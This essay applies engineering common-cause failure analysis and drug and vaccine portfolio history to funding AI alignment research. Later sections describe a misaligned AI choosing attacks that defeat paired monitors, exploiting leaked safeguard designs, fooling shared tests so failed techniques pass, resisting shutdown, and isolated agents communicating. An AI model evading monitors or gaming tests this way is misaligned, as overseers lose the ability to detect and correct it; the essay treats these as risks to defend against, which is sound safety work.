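A percentage point of false alarms does more than twice as much harm as one of missed detections, because a false alarm makes three promising teams abandon their work. With a 40 per cent detection rate and 20 per cent false alarms, the funder would do better without the test. A test with no false alarms must detect a false assumption about half the time to beat the independent bet's 0.384, and that rises to about 72 per cent of the time with 10 per cent false alarms.

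The funder can limit the harm from false alarms by leaving one team on the original approach, which is better than moving all three if *f* is more than about a quarter of *s*. For example, if the test detects 80 per cent of false assumptions but also rejects 30 per cent of true ones, moving all three teams gives 0.433 and moving two gives 0.419.

A test is also useless if it relies on the assumption it is meant to check. The Certification Management Team makes a similar point about aircraft monitors, which must not be vulnerable to the same mistake as the function they monitor. If three bets depend on the assumption that models do not recognise tests, a staged test that models can recognise will not show that the assumption is false.

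A perfect test that costs as much as one bet is still the best use of the money that would have paid for a fourth. If it costs as much as two, the funder has to drop one of the three teams, and the chance of joint failure is then 0.441, which is worse than funding four similar bets. The test helps less when β is small. With a β of 0.1, the chance of joint failure is 0.332 even with a perfect test, compared with 0.266 with a fourth similar bet.

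If the test is free, the funder can run it and also add a bet. A fourth similar bet then lowers the chance of joint failure to 0.237, and an independent one lowers it to 0.269. The order has reversed because a similar bet can now switch to an independent approach if the assumption is false, and it has a better chance of success until then.

### Holding an approach in reserve

These figures assume that a team can change direction late and still have a 15 per cent chance of success. If it has to start from nothing, the chance may be much lower. At 5 per cent, the option with a perfect test gives 0.402, about the same as adding a fourth similar bet without a test. Each replacement needs about a 7 per cent chance of success for the test to match an independent bet that starts now.

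A reserve approach is one that a funder keeps ready without fully developing it. A few researchers might maintain its code, try it on each new generation of models and record what a larger team would need. If that work keeps the replacements' chance of success at 15 per cent instead of 5, it lowers the chance of joint failure from 0.402 to 0.316. Spending the same money on a fourth similar team would lower it only to 0.340. If the test detected only 60 per cent of false assumptions, the reserve would reduce the risk by only 60 per cent as much. With no test or other warning, it would not reduce the risk at all, because nobody would know when to use it.

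Dung and Mai suggest POST agents as a backup in case current training methods produce AI systems that resist being shut down. POST agents are a proposed kind of AI system that would not resist shutdown.

A general promise to switch approaches if something goes wrong is a weak defence. The Certification Management Team gives little credit to pilots' ability to rescue an aircraft from an unknown design error, because they would have to notice the problem and respond correctly in time. That usually requires specific alerts and procedures, and possibly training. A funder should likewise decide in advance what result would trigger the switch, who would make the decision and which teams would move. Otherwise, teams that have spent years on the old approach will have good reason to delay the switch by asking for another experiment.

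The reserve also must not depend on the assumption whose failure it insures against. Ariane 5's backup unit was already running when the active unit failed, but it had failed for the same reason.

### Signs of a paper exercise

Independence requirements can produce a lot of paperwork without changing any decisions. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* describes plant operators spending considerable resources to show that a failure could not have spread. They often tested the surviving equipment or looked for differences between small parts, while ignoring the management problems behind the original failure. The NRC does not accept a successful test of the surviving equipment as evidence that the risk was lower.

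A reviewer of a research portfolio should be suspicious if:

- the claims list differences between bets without naming a cause that those differences would protect against
- the teams compare software and datasets in detail but do not mention that one adviser chose both their benchmarks
- the main evidence that two bets are independent is that both are going well
- a team calls its method too simple to hide a mistake, but has not shown this for the method as a whole
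- the teams wrote their claims after the funder had chosen the grants
- an outsider cannot find the reasons for a decision without asking the people who made it
- no claim has failed, and no pair has any remaining exposure

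## Drug and vaccine portfolios that shared an assumption

Nobody can yet test whether approaches to alignment research fail independently, because the AI systems they are meant for do not exist. In medicine, the outcomes of some research portfolios are known. Drug companies spent decades on Alzheimer's drugs that depended on one theory of the disease, and most of those drugs failed. In 2020 the US government backed six covid vaccines that all targeted the same viral protein, and most of them worked.

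### Running approaches in parallel

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) drew on RAND Corporation studies of US Air Force research. He recommended running several projects in parallel in the early, cheap stages if the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reworks an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 0.4 probability of testing as a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the air force can drop a poor design if the other is good, so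 the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months.

These figures depend on the designs being independent. A second prototype costs $10 million and saves $50 million when the first is poor and the second is good, so it recovers its cost only if that happens at least 20 per cent of the time. With independent designs, it happens 24 per cent of the time. If a poor first design raised the chance of a poor second one from 60 to 67 per cent, the net saving would disappear, although development would still be quicker.

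Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper strategy of building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With up to three prototypes, the expected cost is $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. A shared cause of failure strengthens the case for this slower strategy, because the first failure is then evidence that the other designs may fail too, and it comes before anyone has paid for them.

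### Why competitors choose similar projects

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing research teams. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward. If one team tries a different approach, its rival is more likely to succeed when that team fails. Society gains from this, but the team does not, so competing teams choose projects that are too similar.

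For example, suppose one team uses a popular method with a 0.3 chance of success. A second team can use the same method, in which case both teams succeed or fail together, or an unusual method with an independent 0.15 chance. If both teams succeed, they split the prize. The second team can expect 0.15 of the prize from the popular method and about 0.13 from the unusual one, so it picks the popular method. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 0.30, compared with 0.405 if the second team had picked the unusual method.

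The bias toward similar projects appears only when unusual methods cost more or are less likely to work. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that neither firms nor society prefers correlated projects for their own sake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams would choose methods as different as possible if it cost them nothing. A funder who pays for both teams does not have this bias, but researchers competing for its grants may still propose similar projects.

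### Correlation between drug projects

Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, simulated a fund that would raise $575 million in shares and debt to develop 23 early-stage drugs for rare diseases. Earlier versions of the model had treated the drugs as independent. Lo and Siah used a single-factor Gaussian copula, which in its standard form gives each project a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

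Here M is luck that all the projects share, ε is luck specific to one project, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A project passes a stage of testing if its score is above a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the usual success rate. ρ is the correlation between any two projects' scores.

As ρ rose from 0 to 0.4, the chance that shareholders would lose money rose from 10.9 to 24.4 per cent, and the chance of default on the riskier debt rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. The chance of a return above 25 per cent a year also rose, from 6.7 to 20.2 per cent, but this would not help a funder who needs only one success. Lo and Siah assumed a main value of 0.2 for ρ because they could find no historical estimates.

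The choice of model matters as much as the value of ρ. If ten research bets each have a 0.7 chance of failing, the copula model with a ρ of 0.2 gives a 0.10 probability that all ten fail. A beta-factor model with the same dependence between each pair has a β of 0.31 and gives 0.22. Bad shared luck in the copula model seldom makes a bet hopeless, as with programs that face uneven difficulty, so the model would understate the risk from a false assumption that defeats every bet.

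Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, looked for correlation in actual approvals. They grouped drugs by target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. A drug's chance of approval was 0.94 percentage points higher for each percentage point increase in the approval rate of the other drugs with the same target. Drugs that share a target can succeed together as well as fail together. All 183 trials of 16 drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor failed, but regulators have approved at least nine antibodies aimed at the cancer targets PD-1 and PD-L1.

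The 0.94 is not a β. It probably overstates what a funder could have known in advance, because part of the link between approvals comes from companies copying the first PD-1 drugs after seeing them work.

Conter and Ion also simulated portfolios of 20 drugs drawn at random from their whole database. The number of approvals had a standard deviation of 1.81, almost exactly the 1.82 expected for independent drugs with the same approval rate. They then built portfolios by picking targets at random and including every drug aimed at each one. For drugs that started development in any year from 1998 to 2013, these clustered portfolios produced fewer approvals per dollar relative to their risk. A funder can get close to independence by choosing at random from a large and varied field, but not by specialising in a few targets.

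### Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid

Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up starts the disease. *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease, why have anti-amyloid therapies not yet slowed* (Haass and Selkoe, 2022) sets out the genetic evidence. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene from which amyloid-beta is made, and they develop Alzheimer's early. A mutation found in Iceland cuts amyloid-beta production by about 40 per cent and protects against the disease.

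Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, classified 497 mid-stage and late-stage Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and 2026. Of these, 153 targeted amyloid, including 11 of the 12 largest. In 2018, more than half of the drugs in phase 3, the last stage before approval, targeted amyloid, according to *Pharmacotherapy of Alzheimer's Disease*.

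Counting trials exaggerates the number of separate approaches. The 11 large amyloid trials tested only six drugs, of two types. Three were antibodies that bind amyloid-beta, and three were BACE inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps produce it.

The next table gives Haass and Selkoe's explanations for some of the failures. The last column adds a judgement about how far each cause could spread.

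| Drug or group | What went wrong | Reach of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AN1792, a vaccine | Inflammation around the brain after one or two doses | Mainly this drug |
| R-flurbiprofen | Very little reached the brain | This drug |
| Tramiprosate and scyllo-inositol | No evidence that either lowered amyloid | Probably separate for each drug |
| Semagacestat | Severe side effects from blocking an enzyme with other functions | Drugs that block the same enzyme |
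| Bapineuzumab, an antibody | Brain swelling led to very low doses | Antibodies that clear plaque |
| Solanezumab, an antibody | No documented plaque removal, and about a quarter of patients did not have Alzheimer's | This drug's way of working, and any trial that selected patients in the same way |
| Five BACE inhibitors | Side effects from blocking an enzyme with other functions | The whole group |

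The BACE inhibitors are the clearest common-cause failure. Different companies developed different molecules, but all blocked an enzyme that the brain also uses for other purposes. *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the drugs lowered amyloid-beta but none helped patients.

Reviewers disagree about why individual drugs failed. *Unraveling the Gordian knot* attributes the failure of the BACE inhibitor verubecestat to toxicity, while *Navigating the treatment landscape of Alzheimer's disease* emphasises that it lowered amyloid without slowing decline. Both can be true, just as a pump failure can have more than one cause even though the nuclear database allows only one.

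Running these trials in parallel was expensive because they shared risks. Verubecestat's large trial began in November 2012 and failed in early 2017. Companies started two more large BACE trials in July and October 2016, months before that result. Guth writes that sponsors took a third BACE inhibitor into phase 3 after the first two had failed, but these dates do not support that for the large trials. The sponsors did have a warning from a 2014 paper, which argued that the enzyme was needed for healthy connections between brain cells.

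The older failures are weaker evidence about the hypothesis. A trial of a drug that barely reaches the brain can't show whether removing amyloid helps. Most early trials did not use brain scans to measure amyloid, so their sponsors often could not tell whether the drug had failed to remove amyloid or removing it had failed to help patients. This shared omission did not cause the failures, but it made them much less informative.

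A long run of failures is also weak evidence of a common cause when success is rare. If each of 20 drugs had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, all 20 would fail 36 per cent of the time.

### What the later approvals show

Haass and Selkoe support the hypothesis, and supporters could protect any theory by finding a separate excuse for each failure. But in July 2022 they also predicted that better-run trials of three antibodies, lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab, might soon give more convincing evidence that removing amyloid slows decline.

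In two of the three trial programmes, the drug slowed patients' decline. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo, a 27 per cent difference. Donanemab slowed decline on another scale by 35 per cent in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, and by 22 per cent in all patients. Gantenerumab failed, and it removed less plaque than its developers had expected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024.

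These results rule out the simplest common-cause explanation, that amyloid has nothing to do with the decline. They fit a weaker claim, that removing plaque helps a little if a drug removes enough of it. The FDA had already noticed that antibodies that removed more plaque tended to preserve function better. Guth replies that plaque removal and benefit are not correlated in the lecanemab and donanemab trials. The FDA was comparing different drugs, so both observations could be correct.

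Guth also doubts that the benefit matters to patients, citing a finding that even halting the disease completely would not reach the published threshold for a meaningful difference in mild dementia. But if a perfect drug would miss that threshold, missing it does not show that these drugs are useless. It is harder to judge whether the benefit justifies the risk of brain swelling and bleeding.

Most drugs aimed at other targets failed too. Guth lists recent failures of drugs that act on immune cells, metabolism and tau, another protein that builds up in the disease. A funder who had moved money out of amyloid would have avoided the BACE problem but probably would not have found a better drug.

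Starting treatment too late could have caused failures in both groups. In people with inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid-beta levels in the spinal fluid begin to change about 25 years before symptoms, but nearly all the trials enrolled people who already had symptoms. Guth reports early evidence from 2025 that gantenerumab, which failed in patients with symptoms, may delay dementia if given before symptoms begin. That evidence comes from an extension without a placebo group, so late treatment remains only a suspected common cause.

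### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, was the US government's programme to speed up covid vaccines. Its leaders deliberately spread their support over several platforms (general technologies for making vaccines). No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use, so relying on that platform alone would have been a considerable risk. The efficacy figures below come from separate trials, so they are not directly comparable.

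| Vaccine | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 95 per cent efficacy, US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 94 per cent efficacy, US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Adenovirus vector | 66 per cent efficacy, US authorisation in February 2021 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Adenovirus vector | 74 per cent efficacy in its US trial, never authorised there but widely used elsewhere |
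| Novavax | Protein | 90 per cent efficacy, US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Weak response in older adults delayed the first version, and no US authorisation followed |

Vaccines on the same platform tended to have similar problems. Both adenovirus vaccines caused rare but dangerous blood clots, and both protein vaccines arrived late. Three pairs of vaccines are too few to measure a correlation, but a portfolio with only one of those platforms would have done much worse.

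All six vaccines were designed to generate immunity to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. If that immunity had not protected people, all six would have failed, whatever their platform. Researchers had good reason to expect protection, because antibodies to the spike proteins of related viruses had protected animals. But some animal studies of earlier SARS vaccines had raised the possibility that vaccination could make the disease worse.

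Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 0.1 chance that spike was the wrong target, and that each vaccine otherwise had an independent 0.5 chance of failing. All six would then fail with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁶ = 0.114.

Almost all of that risk comes from the shared target. A seventh spike vaccine would lower it only to 0.107, while an independent vaccine with a different target and a 0.2 chance of success would lower it to 0.091. The shared target let every team build on the same earlier research, and once trials showed that spike worked, it no longer added any risk of joint failure. The good outcome does not show that the risk was negligible when the programme chose its vaccines.

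The assumption also held for only a limited time. The Omicron variant, identified in November 2021, had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein. Protection against infection fell for all the spike vaccines together, although protection against severe illness fell less. An auditor whose time window ended in 2020 would have missed this partial common-cause failure, which appeared within the next two years.

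### Filling in the checklist beforehand

The warning that mattered is easy to find once you know how these stories ended. For a fairer assessment, the next table uses only what people knew by a cut-off date, which is the end of 2014 for Alzheimer's drugs and May 2020 for vaccines. It lists assumptions that turned out to be true as well as those that did not.

| Shared assumption | Evidence at the time | What happened |
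|---|---|---|
| Lowering amyloid slows decline | Strong genetic support, but two antibodies had failed in large trials | True for some antibodies, with a modest benefit |
| Blocking the BACE enzyme is safe | A published warning | False |
| Treatment can wait until symptoms appear | Signs that the disease starts decades earlier | Still unresolved |
| Immunity to spike protects people | Animal studies of related viruses | True, but less so after Omicron |
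| Vaccination does not make the disease worse | Warnings from some animal studies | True |
| Enough people will catch covid during the trials | Uncertain forecasts | True |

An auditor could have written every row in time, but the evidence column would not have shown which assumptions were false. There were published warnings about BACE inhibitors and about the risk that vaccines might worsen disease, but only the warning about BACE inhibitors came true.

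Guth's test is too easy to pass, because in most fields someone has published an alternative to the leading theory. He shows that each of the 12 largest trials began after someone had published an alternative explanation of the disease. One began nine months after a laboratory study found that amyloid-beta can kill microbes, but a single result of that kind was not a good reason to cancel a drug programme.

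An auditor in 2014 would therefore have had little basis for telling companies to abandon amyloid, and following that advice could have deprived patients of lecanemab and donanemab. The list would have been grounds only for advising companies to use scans to confirm that patients had amyloid and that the drugs removed it, to wait for verubecestat's result before starting more large BACE trials, and to put more money into treating people before symptoms appeared.

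## Where the engineering model stops fitting research

Blocking the BACE enzyme is either safe or unsafe, and the answer is the same for every drug that blocks it. An auditor in 2014 could have judged how likely it was to be safe, but could not have measured a frequency, as engineers do with pump failures. Research differs from a reactor in this and several other ways, each of which raises an objection to using the engineers' methods.

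### One-off facts

In reactor data, β is the fraction of failures that come from shared causes. If β is 0.1 for a type of pump, about ten of its next hundred failures should have a shared cause. But if three alignment programmes all assume that future models will write down the plans they act on, that assumption will turn out either true or false, so a β of 0.5 for these programmes is not a frequency. A critic could object that it measures only the auditor's uncertainty, and that a formula designed for pumps makes it look like data.

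The critic is right about what the number means, but the formula still works. The auditor calculates the chance of joint failure twice, first supposing the assumption is false and then supposing it is true, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each case seems. This gives the exact formula again, with c as a degree of belief. Unlike a frequency, c should eventually move to 0 or 1. A good experiment might move it from 0.35 to 0.05 or 0.9, changing the outlook for all three programmes at once.

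Engineers have had to combine frequencies with one-off facts too. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a backup "possibly perfect".

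Let p_A be the probability that the main system, A, fails when the reactor needs it, and p_B the probability that the backup, B, has a design fault. Leaving aside hardware breakdowns, both systems can fail together only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. But B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever happens on a particular occasion. If we already know p_A, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A fails this time. Therefore

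P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, multiplying them implies that both systems fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. For two ordinary systems, multiplying would be a mistake, because situations that are hard for one may also be hard for the other.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor should trust B less as well. Suppose an assessor thinks that p_A and p_B are either both 0.1 or both 0.5, with equal probability. Each averages 0.3, and multiplying the averages gives 0.09, but the average of the products is 0.13. Littlewood and Rushby deal with such connections by adding C, the probability of a flaw that defeats both systems:

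P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no such flaw exists. If C is 0.00001, the earlier figures for A and B give a bound of about 0.00002. Reducing P_A and P_B to 0.0001 each would make their product a thousand times smaller but only halve the bound.

This argument suits a finished safeguard better than a research programme. Software without faults always works, but a research programme can rest on a true assumption and still finish late. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a programme's assumption is false and, if the assumption is true, a 0.5 chance that the programme fails for other reasons. Its overall chance of failing is 0.7, so an auditor who entered 0.4 as P_B would understate the risk. If both events are one-off facts, such as the truth of two theories, the auditor can multiply their probabilities only by judging that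 the two are unrelated. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", which may be a better model for assumptions that hold in nearly every case.

### Teams that learn from each other

A research team can change course when another team's project fails, which a pump cannot do when the pump next to it breaks. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) studies how drug companies that learn of a competitor's failure decide whether to continue their own projects. Good ideas also spread between teams. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) links drug candidates to similar molecules that companies developed later, and finds that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs. The beta-factor model has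 a parameter for shared failure but none for success that spreads from one team to another.

How much this omission matters depends on how many successes the plan needs. Suppose three teams pursue independent bets, each with a 0.7 chance of failing, and once any team succeeds, each team that failed has a 0.5 chance of succeeding by copying it. If the plan needs two successes, copying reduces its chance of failure from 0.784 to 0.453. If it needs only one, the chance stays at 0.343, because teams have nothing to copy until one has succeeded. Sharing helps such a plan only if teams pass on partial results before any of them has a complete technique.

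Isolating teams to keep them independent would cut off those partial results, and Salako and Strigini found no general rule for when independence is worth that loss. Suppose three isolated teams would fail independently, each with probability 0.7. If sharing results lowers that probability to 0.6 but raises β from 0 to 0.3, the chance that all three fail falls from 0.343 to 0.290. Sharing would be worthwhile for any β below about 0.47.

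If all researchers hear about an unlucky early result, they may all abandon a good method. Zollman (2007) ran a computer simulation in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* and found that scientists who knew less about their colleagues' results were sometimes more reliable as a group, but slower. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms for keeping approaches diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. That delay matters more to a funder who needs a technique within two years than to one who can wait twenty.

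An auditor can allow for learning by adding arrows to the diagram where one team could use another's results. The auditor can also repeat the calculation after each important result, because a single β fixed at the start would soon be out of date.

### An opponent as the common cause

Unlike a fire in an industrial plant, a misaligned AI system might search for the weakest point in its safeguards, and might attack several safeguards at once. Their failures would then depend on the system's ability and on what it knew about them, so analysts could not rely on any correlation measured in advance.

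Computer security has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks because the defender does not know when the next attack will come or whether it will work, even if the attacker knows exactly what they are doing. For a one-off attack, the probability has to be a degree of belief.

The Internet's domain name system has 13 root servers, any one of which is supposed to be enough. Local accidents at different sites are close to independent. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times the effort of attacking one, but a software flaw present in every server would let the attacker into all of them with little extra work. If one corrupted server could subvert the rest, the fault tree's AND gate (the system fails only if every server fails) would become an OR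 gate (it fails if any server does), and extra servers would only give the attacker more targets. A group of AI monitors that trust each other's reports could have the same weakness.

An attacker can also choose the situation. Models of design diversity average over situations, weighting each by how often it occurs, which makes sense when nobody is choosing them. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same mathematics to pairs of intrusion detectors and recommend measuring each detector separately against each type of attack. The table gives invented figures for two monitors whose misses are independent within each type of attack.

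| Type of attack | Share of past attacks | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Averaged over past attacks, each monitor misses about 32 per cent, and 3.6 per cent get past both. If the monitors were independent with the same averages, 10.4 per cent would get past both. But an attacker who knows these figures will use only the third type, and 9 per cent of those attacks will get past both monitors. The defender should therefore judge the pair by the attack type it handles worst. Reducing B's miss rate on the third type to 10 per cent would lower the pair's miss rate on that type to 3 per cent, the same as for the others. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", in which each defence is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the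 others.

The 2023 blog post's argument for combining many alignment techniques relies partly on keeping the defences secret. According to the post, if the defenders are careful, a misaligned system could not learn what the defences are without setting off alarms. Some defences would also limit the system's abilities directly, making it less able to attack the others.

Keeping safeguard designs secret works best if they do not all leak together. Suppose an AI system defeats each of three safeguards with probability 0.6 if it knows the design and 0.1 if it doesn't, and each design has a 0.2 chance of leaking. Overall, each safeguard then fails with probability 0.2. If the leaks are independent, all three safeguards fail with probability 0.008. If the designs are in one file and leak together, that probability is 0.044, more than five times as high.

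Isolation may be difficult to maintain. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate. Developers can keep secret which monitors run where, even when a technique is public. Despite that secrecy, a more capable system may be better at defeating every safeguard, so a β measured on today's models could be too low for later ones.

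### Failures that look like success

Plant staff find most failures of standby equipment by trying to start it, but a failed alignment technique may still pass its tests. According to Littlewood and Rushby, test results support a reliability figure only if situations occur in testing as often as they would in real use and the results are judged correctly. An auditor cannot assume that either condition holds for models that recognise tests.

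Suppose three techniques each have a 0.7 chance of not working, independently of one another. Suppose also that there is a 0.3 chance that models can fool the test the teams share, in which case every technique passes. Otherwise, the test is always right. The next table shows what an auditor should conclude from a pass.

| Result | Chance that the models fooled the test | Chance that a given technique is a failure |
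|---|---|---|
| One technique tested, and it passes | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| All three tested, and all pass | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The second and third passes make it less likely that the first technique works. All three techniques would really succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, so a test that gives false passes is a much better explanation. A funder who saw only the list of results might think the portfolio had done unusually well.

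Planted flaws, which can show how often evaluators make the same mistake, also help here. The teams should discard the results if a technique they know does not work also passes.

Tests can also check the wrong thing. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers controlled how fuel was pumped between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. The aircraft's logic selected a computer that was calculating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

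Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check what matters for the safety of the whole system, such as whether there is fuel in the tanks, instead of whether each part meets its specification. Likewise, a good score on a team's own benchmark shows only that a technique meets the team's specification, so a funder should also ask for evidence about how models behave in use.

### Causes that nobody listed

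A checklist covers only causes that someone has thought of. The most dangerous assumption in alignment research may be one so widely shared that no researcher would think to write it down. Adding rows cannot solve this problem, because the auditor cannot know when the list is complete.

British safety assessors use a claim limit, which is the lowest failure probability they will accept however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby report limits of around one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, and a recommended limit of one in 100,000 for common-cause failures in civil nuclear systems. They interpret these limits as an admission that some doubt will always remain about the requirements and the causes of failure common to every channel.

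A funder could adopt a similar allowance. If ten independent bets each have a 0.7 chance of failing, they all fail with probability 0.028. If the funder adds a 0.1 chance of an unlisted cause that would make them all fail, that probability rises to 0.125. The funder should not lower the allowance because a search for shared causes finds nothing, since the allowance is for causes that such searches miss.

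Research has no agreed figure for this allowance. A funder could make a rough estimate by comparing old checklists with what later went wrong. If four of twelve failed projects ended for reasons not on the list, the list is missing a good deal. The allowance need not be as high as a third, because some of those reasons would have affected only one project.

In their review of software practices, Littlewood and Strigini suggest two ways to choose what to diversify. A manager can concentrate on the parts of development that seem most likely to cause common failures or, because nobody can identify all the main threats, make the projects differ as completely as possible. The second approach gives some protection against causes that nobody identified, but it usually costs more.

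### Many weak bets or one strong one

Funding an extra team leaves less money for the others. A funder that can afford one team with a 0.5 chance of success might instead split the money between two teams with a 0.3 chance each. If the two teams are independent, both fail with probability 0.49, so the split makes almost no difference. If β is 0.3, both fail with probability 0.51, and the single team is slightly better. Splitting the money between five independent teams would help only if each still had at least a 13 per cent chance of success. Where an experiment needs a minimum amount of computing power, a team with a fifth of the money may have no chance.

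Software engineers have had a similar debate. In 1997, Hatton argued that several diverse versions of a program were more effective than one good version, and that they should become more cost-effective as ordinary programming improved. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) compared this claim with data from two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, better programs seemed to gain more from being combined. In the other, combining programs helped less under the conditions of use in which each program was more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence for a general rule in either direction.

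Nelson's strategy of running several projects through a cheap first stage and then concentrating on the best avoids some of this problem. But it works only if the first stage shows which project is best. A funder who cannot tell a real success from a false one may put all the remaining money into the technique that is best at passing tests.

### The dispute over numbers

Someone who accepts all these objections might keep the diagrams but drop the arithmetic. A result such as 0.451 looks like a measurement, and people can easily forget the guesses behind it once it appears in a funding decision.

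Software engineers face a similar problem. Littlewood and colleagues found that diversity improves reliability, but that knowing a system is diverse does not help an assessor quantify its reliability.

Nuclear engineers face the same question with digital controls. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to software because nobody knows when the conditions that make a faulty program fail will next occur. Some people used to argue that it did not apply, because the program always fails in the same conditions. Ma and colleagues treat the joint failure of redundant copies of one program as an ordinary common-cause failure. If a fault in the control system disables several pumps and valves, they want analysts to enter it in the model of the plant as a known dependency.

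The argument for using numbers is that people make the same judgements without them, but less visibly. A reviewer who calls two bets "fairly independent" has made an estimate that nobody can check. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions. Writing down the figures also lets others see which belief the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

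Bounds can avoid some of the false precision. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, calculate the worst case for two teams that work in isolation by the same method, using only the difficulty of the easiest and hardest situations. The same reasoning works for three research teams. Suppose each has a 0.7 chance of failing on average, and at least a 0.5 chance in every possible future. The worst case is a 0.4 chance of a future in which the approach cannot work, and a 0.6 chance of one in which each team fails half the time. All three then fail with probability

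0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³ = 0.475.

The best case is independence, which gives 0.343. The funder can report this range without estimating how difficult each future would be. The range still depends on the two judgements about the teams' chances and on the teams being isolated.

The result should also reflect doubts about the inputs. For systems with a possibly perfect backup, Littlewood and Rushby describe the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 0.0001, the assessor can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. With confidence levels of 80 and 70 per cent, which would be high for research, the rule guarantees only 50 per cent confidence in the result.

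Numbers are therefore most useful to a funder for comparing options and finding the assumption that matters most, and much less useful for forecasting whether a portfolio will fail. The table sorts the main tools on this basis.

| Tool | Does it transfer to research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees and cut sets | Transfers | The logic is the same for one-off facts and repeated events |
| Separating root causes from coupling factors | Transfers | A funder can correct a mistake or stop several bets from sharing it |
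| Independence claims for pairs of bets | Transfers | They need reasons and evidence, not failure rates |
| Screening checklist | Transfers with changes | The features need research equivalents, and unlisted causes need an allowance |
| Exact beta-factor formula | Transfers with changes | The common cause's probability is a degree of belief, and the formula leaves out learning |
| Difficulty functions | Transfers with changes | They support comparisons and bounds, but nobody can measure them for research |
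| "Possibly perfect" argument | Transfers with changes | It suits a finished safeguard, but a research programme can fail even if its assumption is true |
| Claim limits | Transfers with changes | The principle applies, but research has no agreed figure |
| Staggered tests | Transfers with changes | They help only if the tests can reveal the failure and teams can still change course |
| Isolated teams | Transfers with changes | Isolation can reduce shared mistakes, but it also stops useful results from spreading |
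| Usual approximate beta-factor formula | Does not transfer | It assumes that failures are rare |
| β and alpha factors from plant records | Does not transfer | Equipment failures are not evidence of how often research bets share a cause |
| Average failure rates as a measure of safety from an opponent | Does not transfer | An opponent can choose the situation in which the defences are weakest |
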